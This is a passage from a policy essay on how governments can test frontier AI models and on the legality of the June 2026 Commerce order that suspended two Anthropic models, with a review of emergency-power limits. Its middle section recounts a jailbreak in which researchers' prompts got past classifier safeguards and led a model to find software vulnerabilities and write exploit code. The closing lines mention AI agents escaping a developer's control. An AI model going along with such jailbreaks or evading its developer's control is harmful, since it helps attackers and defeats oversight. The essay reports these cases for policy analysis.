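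Barring staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave the agency would reduce this temptation, but would also deter some applicants. Agencies could adopt a less restrictive rule that bars testers from reviewing models made by a former employer or by a company with which they are discussing a job. But with only about five frontier developers, a small team might run out of people allowed to review a particular model.

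Money and equipment can create dependence too. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory won't regulate either company, but the government may find it harder to act against suppliers that such work relies on.

In the United States, the evidence of political control over CAISI is stronger than the evidence of capture by AI companies. White House officials stopped the public reports, while OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI more money. OpenAI's support could still serve its own interests if it helped write the tests, so a bigger budget should come with rules on who writes them.

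### Ways to get more capacity

Higher pay helps agencies hire experts, but it may not be enough. UK AISI recruited more than 100 technical staff even though its top salary was well below what senior researchers can earn at an AI developer, so some experts will accept less money for public work. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, Congress allowed special pay for engineers at the American offshore drilling regulator, yet the GAO reported in 2014 that the Interior Department was still struggling to hire and keep them because oil companies paid more.

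Kratsios told Congress that he wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025, uses this approach. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for up to two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. It is too new to have much of a record, but it seems better suited to modernising government software than to supplying the few specialists who can test a frontier model. OpenAI, Google and xAI are among its partner companies, so recruits may be thinking about their next employer from the start. Khan notes that the faster hiring rules Congress created for its semiconductor programme shorten recruitment but don't close the pay gap.

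Universities can lend agencies staff who have fewer conflicts of interest than AI developers' employees. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets American agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits. The borrowed staff can stay on their employer's payroll while the agency reimburses the employer. The National Science Foundation has relied on such visitors for decades. The law doesn't cover companies, so CAISI could borrow a professor of computer security this way but not an engineer from a developer. Borrowing staff would be most useful before a crisis, because a professor who has already worked with the agency can start within a day of a warning.

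Charging companies fees has the best record of speeding up an agency's work. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews and use the money to hire reviewers. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry each time, which gives companies influence over how the agency works. If five frontier AI developers split the cost of an agency with a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, a small amount for companies of their size. Congress could set the fee by law and require it whether or not a company had a model under review, so no developer could threaten to withhold it.

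Contractors can add staff quickly, but an agency needs its own experts to supervise them. The US federal government used dozens of contracts to build HealthCare.gov, its health insurance website, which failed when it opened in October 2013. The Government Accountability Office blamed poor planning and oversight by the agency in charge. An agency that tests frontier AI models would also face conflicts of interest, because many of the firms able to evaluate the models also work for their developers.

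AI tools may eventually save the most labour. UK AISI has already built Inspect, free testing software that researchers in other countries also use, and AI could help to read the results. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of an agent checked only its final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't look at every step could miss a serious mistake, but reading thousands of records of those steps by hand would take far too long.

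The best models for reviewing AI developers come from those same developers. An agency could use one company's model to examine another's and have its own staff check a sample of the results. It should also plant known faults in some of the records to see how many the model misses.

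## What the US executive can do quickly under existing law

Until Congress pays for more testers or passes a law on frontier models, a president who wants to stop a release has to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports, and two Anthropic models went offline three days after their release.

### How two models disappeared for 19 days

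In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from general release. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

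Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem by phone with someone in the administration (ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*).

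The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An official gave Axios a similar account, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, mentions no such request. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the danger, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak.

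In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

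Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called the jailbreak's findings minor and later published a comparison in which all eight other models tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration when given the same exploit task. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but far from unbeatable. The government published no technical evidence, so its case is hard to assess and is weak on the public evidence.

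Anthropic's engineers negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

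Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so unless it refuses such requests, the new classifier may have made little difference to an attacker.

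Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only the company's account of this. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, a share of computing power and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although no American law required such approval.

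### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and regulations based on it. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The notice takes effect at once, with no draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one as broadly as it did in the Anthropic directive.

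The ban on foreigners using the model inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, so the ban's legal basis depends largely on whether answering a foreigner's prompt releases the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model probably isn't an export, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. If access is not a release, Commerce had no power to cut off foreigners living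 in the United States.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Skilled people can work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on bulk questioning much better than it would justify barring a Canadian from asking for help with a spreadsheet.

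The letter's legal citations also fit the order badly. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order barred all foreigners. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which an export control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used before. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

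Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He thinks export law clearly fits a model's weights. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The government might do better to argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary to develop hacking tools. To justify banning all foreign access, however, it would have to show that the safeguards could not block those answers.

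Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. That suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover such use, although Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

### Other powers a president might try

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic during a dispute over military use of Claude. The Act is much better suited to obtaining a product than to keeping one off the market. The president can use its allocation power to control the general distribution of a material only after finding it scarce and essential to defence, and a model that can serve millions of users at once is hardly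 scarce in the ordinary sense.

The Act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the Monday case, a similar demand might get officials the developer's test results by Wednesday, but it would not by itself delay Friday's release.

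The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is broader. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so remote access is less of a problem under IEEPA than under export law. But the Act gives the president little power over an American company selling to Americans. In 2020, two federal courts also relied on its exception for "informational materials" when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. That exception might cover an AI model's answers too, since they look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do.

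In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act further, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The president can still prohibit dealings with foreign adversaries, because the Act expressly gives him that power. He would have more trouble using the Act to charge developers for permission to sell a model abroad. The decision also makes it risky to base any large new scheme on one general verb like "regulate".

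### What a court would ask

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher conclude that, because of this doctrine, requiring approval for frontier models would need a new statute. An agency that sends a letter about two models is claiming a smaller power than that. Judges also disagree about how far the doctrine applies to national security. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case.

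In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court required judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. This weakens any new theory that an agency builds on an old law, but it may help Anthropic's customers less than expected because the crucial word, "release", comes from the Commerce Department's own regulations. Courts can still accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation if the regulation is truly ambiguous.

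Congress also exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies and the basis for the *Loper Bright* decision. A challenger would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, so the government could win in court even if most lawyers thought its reading of the law was wrong.

The First Amendment might provide such a constitutional claim. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court held that its source code was speech. Mark and Scher stress that the case never set a binding precedent. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms and the text people create with models, but not the weights. They add that courts allow a ban on publishing research only if publication would cause direct,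 immediate and irreparable harm, but are more willing to accept a licensing procedure if it has safeguards.

The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Lutnick's letter set no deadline for deciding whether to restore access. If judges treated access to Fable 5 as speech, the lack of a deadline would make the order hard to defend, however serious they thought the danger was.

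One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5's answers are informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, which meant it could argue that the court no longer had a live dispute to decide.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an order meant to create a more regular process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

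Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns about innovation (Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026)).

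Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* shows that the order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners. News reports often described it as a review before public release. The order does not define the trusted partners or specify how long they have exclusive access, so it does not guarantee that the model will ever reach the public. It is also unclear what happens if the testers have not finished in time, or if they find a flaw that the developer refuses to fix. Because the framework is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead with the release.

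The order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to the section that contains it, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. So Lutnick's letter did not breach the order, although it made the word "voluntary" harder to believe. Commerce took the models away before the new tests existed, even though it has only a consultative role in designing them.

### Permission in practice

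On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became available again to listed organisations, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of the public. The company wrote that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* puts the group at about 20 organisations approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. By 8 July, the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

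In this case, the government issued no order, not even a doubtful one. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* cites a New York Times report that officials were also pressing Meta in late June to join the five developers that had already agreed to government reviews.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. He also asked whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to UK AISI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies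 wanted to become trusted partners but did not know how to qualify. One law firm advised its clients to approach the agencies early, which is sensible when there are no criteria, but the need for such advice suggests a poor process.

### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory approval. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he says events proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval. He also argues that delay is unusually expensive for developers because a frontier model earns high margins only in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Anthropic lost about a sixth of it in the 19 days without Fable 5.

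In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the Anthropic order, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together amount to licensing, though none does alone. He worries about partisan abuse. A president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk", so it was poorly placed to ask for trust.

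The government's action is easier to defend than its secrecy suggests. If the jailbreak had given anyone with a subscription Mythos's hacking skills, waiting for a rule would have been reckless. Transformer reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials wanted a safety measure and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available.

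Secrecy about test content is also reasonable, since published questions would help developers train models to pass and might help attackers. But those risks don't explain why the threshold and the list of partners must be secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, accepts pre-release review in principle and points to encryption as an example. For decades the government published the key length above which encryption software needed a licence, but kept its methods of assessing the software classified. An AI threshold is harder to express as one number, but officials could at least publish the kinds of attack that trigger a review.

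The developers' cooperation is weaker evidence, because a company that agrees to a request after the government has punished its rival may be cooperating mainly out of fear. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want government testing, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for mandatory tests by outside experts two days before the letter arrived, but neither company wanted this version.

On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and early July, when two leading developers needed the government's agreement to offer their best models to the public. It is less clear that the term describes a settled system. A licensing law would give developers a test they could pass and a decision they could appeal, and in late 2026 they have neither. They can also still legally ignore the government, though doing so could be expensive.

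### Speed, competence, legality and openness

Commerce issued the June order about a day after Jassy's call, while the Italian regulator's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek took ten days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Commerce was much slower to reverse itself. It took two weeks to restore Mythos 5 to any organisation and 18 days to lift the controls, even though Anthropic disputed the evidence on the first evening.

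The order's competence is harder to defend. It disabled a tool that defenders were using to find flaws before attackers did, and Mowshowitz writes that the NSA lost access to Mythos too. Officials had no agreed scale for rating a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others can find the technique. If other models really could produce the same exploit, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. The order pushed Anthropic to improve its classifier and share more with the government, but a few days of private testing might have achieved the same while the models kept running.

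The method may not work as well next time. It removed the models from everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to map their users by nationality to prepare for future controls. Once a developer can do that, it can obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans. In the Monday case, officials would have delayed the release only abroad, leaving the grid exposed to American attackers.

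Commerce probably had legal authority over the weights, but probably not over ordinary use of the models by foreigners in the United States. No court had settled the question when the controls ended. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted long enough for the Supreme Court to strike it down, but an order that ends after 18 days may never get a full hearing. A government could therefore use the same doubtful power repeatedly if it withdrew each order before a court could rule.

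The administration did worst on openness. The public learned of the order from the company it was aimed at, and could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Officials have not since published the framework, the threshold or the criteria for trusted partners. Publishing a redacted copy of each letter, with the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, would barely slow the government down, because it could publish them after the models were offline.

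## Rules that keep emergency action lawful and temporary

The letter that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 set no end date, and nobody outside the executive had to approve it. It lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department chose to withdraw it. An emergency power is authority that officials may use only in a declared or defined emergency, and it relaxes ordinary procedures such as public comment. Governments need such powers for cases like the Monday warning, but they have often kept them long after the danger passed. Legal scholars disagree about whether rules written beforehand can prevent that.

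### Whether law restrains governments in a crisis

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule think such rules do little to constrain governments in an emergency. They find the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008. Officials respond first, citing old laws or a vague inherent power. Congress then gives them much of what they ask for, and courts do not intervene until the danger has faded.

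Posner and Vermeule, borrowing from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argue that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a danger that may never arise. Once it begins, they are too slow to manage it themselves. On this view, politics is the main restraint on a president. They argue that President Bush claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001 because he had lost popularity and credibility, not because the law was different.

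Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies that law and politics restrain presidents together. Congress attached conditions to spending laws that stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. His opponents needed votes to pass those conditions, but the votes mattered only because a president cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld. Pildes (2012), in *How Much Does Law Constrain the President?*, finds little evidence that presidents are legally unrestrained. He adds that even a president who obeyed the law only when it served his interests would obey it far more often than Posner and Vermeule imply. Truman, for instance, gave the steel mills back as soon as he lost in court. Posner and Vermeule are more convincing about timing. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs about a year after he first imposed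 them, and no court ruled on the June order.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, agrees that law rarely stops a frightened government, but he worries more that if judges and legislators stretch the law to permit an extreme measure, it will tend to stay stretched. He would keep the ordinary rules strict and have officials break them openly when they think they must. The public would then ratify what they did, perhaps through a law protecting them from lawsuits, or punish them by prosecution, impeachment or defeat at an election. Gross expects officials to be cautious because they could not know in advance how the public would respond.

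Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, objects that officials who have treated breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more fear and keep breaking it. Gross's proposal is also poorly suited to AI. His main example is police torturing a prisoner to find a hidden bomb, which they can do without anyone's permission. A president who wants a model withheld needs the developer to obey, and if he admits that the order is illegal, the developer knows it may refuse. The public would have to judge him on evidence that might stay secret. He would also have less to fear than when Gross wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

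John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino would rather write emergency powers into law. *The Law of the Exception* (2004) starts from the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. The Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator, but a consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave within six months. According to Ackerman, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them overstayed. Ferejohn and Pasquino draw two rules from this. The people who declare an emergency should not be the people who use the powers, and the powers should serve only to restore the normal legal order. The June order broke the first rule, since one department decided there was a danger, chose the measure and judged when to end it.

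They also observe that modern democracies seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Instead, legislatures usually pass ordinary laws that give the executive temporary special powers. This is more flexible, but such laws can easily become permanent.

Ackerman wants limits on emergency powers to tighten automatically, but his critics doubt that anyone would enact such limits. *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) argues that if politicians exploit panic to seize lasting powers, as Ackerman says, they are unlikely to pass a law that stops them. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) objects, among other things, that he is vague about which powers the government would gain in an emergency. Ackerman himself also warns that officials who have emergency powers may start using them for moderate problems.

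Vermeule's objection is strong in the week after an attack but weaker in quiet periods. In 1976, two years after President Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law limiting emergency powers. Posner and Vermeule accept that such laws sometimes pass after a scandal, but point out that Congress soon loses the will to enforce them. Good emergency rules therefore have to work even when Congress does nothing.

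### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman wrote about terrorism, specifically the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. Under his scheme, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then ends unless a simple majority votes to continue it for two or three months. After that, the threshold rises in what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", with 60% of the votes required for another two months, 70% for the next two months, and 80% for every later renewal.

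The rising threshold is meant to influence presidents and legislators from the start. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents' votes has a reason to use emergency power sparingly. Legislators who are uneasy about that power can support him in the frightening first week and withdraw their support later without seeming weak. A government also cannot avoid the higher threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one, because the threshold for a new declaration falls only gradually, in the same two-month steps.

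The table applies the scheme to an order suspending a frontier model for six months, under the assumptions that both chambers of Congress must approve, every member votes, and the first renewal lasts two months. The last column shows how many Democrats a Republican president would need if his whole party supported him, based on the seats reported after the November 2026 elections (173 Republicans in the House and 44 in the Senate).

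| How long the suspension could last | Vote needed | House votes | Senate votes | Democrats needed (House, Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | None | – | – | – |
| About 2¼ months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | 45, 7 |
| About 4¼ months | 60% | 261 | 60 | 88, 16 |
| About 6¼ months | 70% | 305 | 70 | 132, 26 |
| Longer, two months at a time | 80% | 348 | 80 | 175, 36 |

A six-month suspension would thus need three votes, and the last would need broad support from both parties. Making the first renewal three months long would not change the number of votes. The June order would have needed one vote, about a week after Commerce issued it, and Lutnick would have had to explain the jailbreak to Congress while the evidence was still in dispute.

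Legislators can only judge a renewal if they know what has happened. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The governing party chooses the chair from three opposition candidates. The committees see every document immediately and report to the other members before each vote, in secret session if necessary. They decide how much to publish. After the emergency ends, an inquiry led by the opposition has a year to report. This would be a workable answer to the secrecy problem in AI, because a few opponents of the president could check classified test results without publishing details that would help attackers.

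The escalator suits detention better than it suits the suspension of an AI model. Ackerman expects the need for emergency measures to fade as the public calms down, but a model that can break into power grids stays just as dangerous until grid operators fix the weaknesses or the developer improves the safeguards. Yet at the 70% stage, 31 senators could end the suspension, and the developer would have about four months to lobby them before that vote. A company that loses sales also suffers much less than an innocent person in a cell, so there is less reason to raise the required majority so steeply. For orders against a product, a legislature could reasonably stop at 60%.

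Still, six months is a long time in AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in that time, and rival models may well have the same dangerous skill before the last vote. Each renewal should therefore include a new test comparing the suspended model with those on the market. If they all have the dangerous skill, Congress needs to pass a general law instead of another extension.

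South Africa's constitution has a simple version of the escalator. Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a majority vote, but later extensions need 60%, and each can last up to three months. Ackerman was encouraged by it but doubted that it would restrain a party that regularly won large majorities. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament. It lasted just over two years.

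### How time limits have worked

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows what happens when an emergency continues by default. A president's declaration unlocks more than 120 powers in other laws. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a short notice. Congress was supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, and the two chambers could end one by a resolution that the president could not veto.

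In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, that such "legislative vetoes" are unconstitutional. Congress amended the Act two years later, so ending an emergency now takes a resolution that the president can veto. Neither chamber voted on such a resolution until 2019. By early 2025, more than 40 emergencies were in force, including one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

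The border emergency was the clearest test of Congress's power to end an emergency. President Trump declared it on 15 February 2019, citing a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (Weitzman 2021), just after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the original National Emergencies Act, those votes would have ended it within a month. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and only 248 House members voted to override him, short of the 286 needed. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

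Even the right to a prompt vote can be blocked. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as days for resolutions against one of Trump's tariff emergencies, so the 1976 deadline for a vote never arrived that year. If a law on AI emergencies lets a power continue until Congress votes against it, a majority friendly to the president can preserve the power by avoiding the vote. Avoiding the vote would end the power under an escalator or a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

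The record of sunset clauses is better but mixed. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress gave these new expiry dates, then renewed them several times with few changes.

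In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had been using the business records provision to collect the phone records of most Americans. Many legislators had voted to renew the provision without knowing this. The next expiry date, in 2015, gave critics a chance to change the law. The provisions lapsed on 1 June, and the following day Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree. Congress has not restored them since, although investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

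Most of the sunset clauses failed at the first renewal, but the remaining ones eventually forced a real change. That change was due in large part to Snowden's leak, which supports Ackerman's emphasis on giving opponents information before they vote. If Congress renewed a power to suspend AI models without knowing how often officials had used it, or against whom, the vote would do little to restrain them.

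Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets much tighter limits. Ministers may make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to, among other things, human welfare, which includes the energy supply. The regulations must be necessary and urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

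An AI system about to disable the power grid would fit this definition quite well. But no government has ever used these powers, so nobody knows how they would work. During the pandemic, ministers relied instead on a public health law and a new Act, just as South Africa's ministers relied on a disaster law. Both cases suggest that a strict emergency law restrains a government only if easier powers are unavailable. A new American law on AI emergencies would therefore also have to specify whether Commerce could still use export controls. If it could, officials would have little reason to follow the stricter procedure.

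In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt looked for misuse of emergency powers across countries. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored how easily each lets a government declare an emergency and how much power the government then gains. They compared these scores with what happened after natural disasters, because governments do not choose when disasters happen. They found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more additional power, and that human rights suffered more where governments could declare emergencies more easily.

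They think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. That is plausible, but the study's design cannot establish it, because countries whose constitutions grant sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. A government may also be able to stop a dangerous AI model before it does any harm, which it cannot do with an earthquake. The study is good reason not to assume that more power produces a better response, but it is weaker evidence for any particular limit on that power.

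### Deciding before the emergency

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by making the main decisions in advance. It would define the events that trigger a power, list what officials may then do, name who reviews their decision, and set the date the power ends. Officials could then act with the legislature's consent as soon as they knew that one of those events had occurred.

For the Monday case, a law might let CAISI delay a model's release for 14 days if tests by the agency or the developer show that the model can complete every step of an attack on a power grid without human help. A judge with security clearance would review the evidence within five days. Any longer delay would need a vote in Congress, and CAISI would publish a summary when the delay ended.

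Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, proposed a version of this idea for companies and governments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, specified protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. In one of his examples, a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to be secured so that ordinary users could not get that help from it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who doubt that AI will become so dangerous can agree to a commitment that will require very little if they are right.

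Some proposals would give the government far broader powers. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would let the head of a new AI agency declare an emergency and halt frontier AI work for up to 60 days without the president's confirmation. Ackerman would let the executive act for only one week before it needed the legislature's approval. The draft SAFE AI Act would also allow emergency orders to halt AI work. Such broad orders may be necessary if AI agents escape a developer's control and nobody knows which model is responsible. But they also carry the greatest risk of abuse, so they need the shortest time limits.

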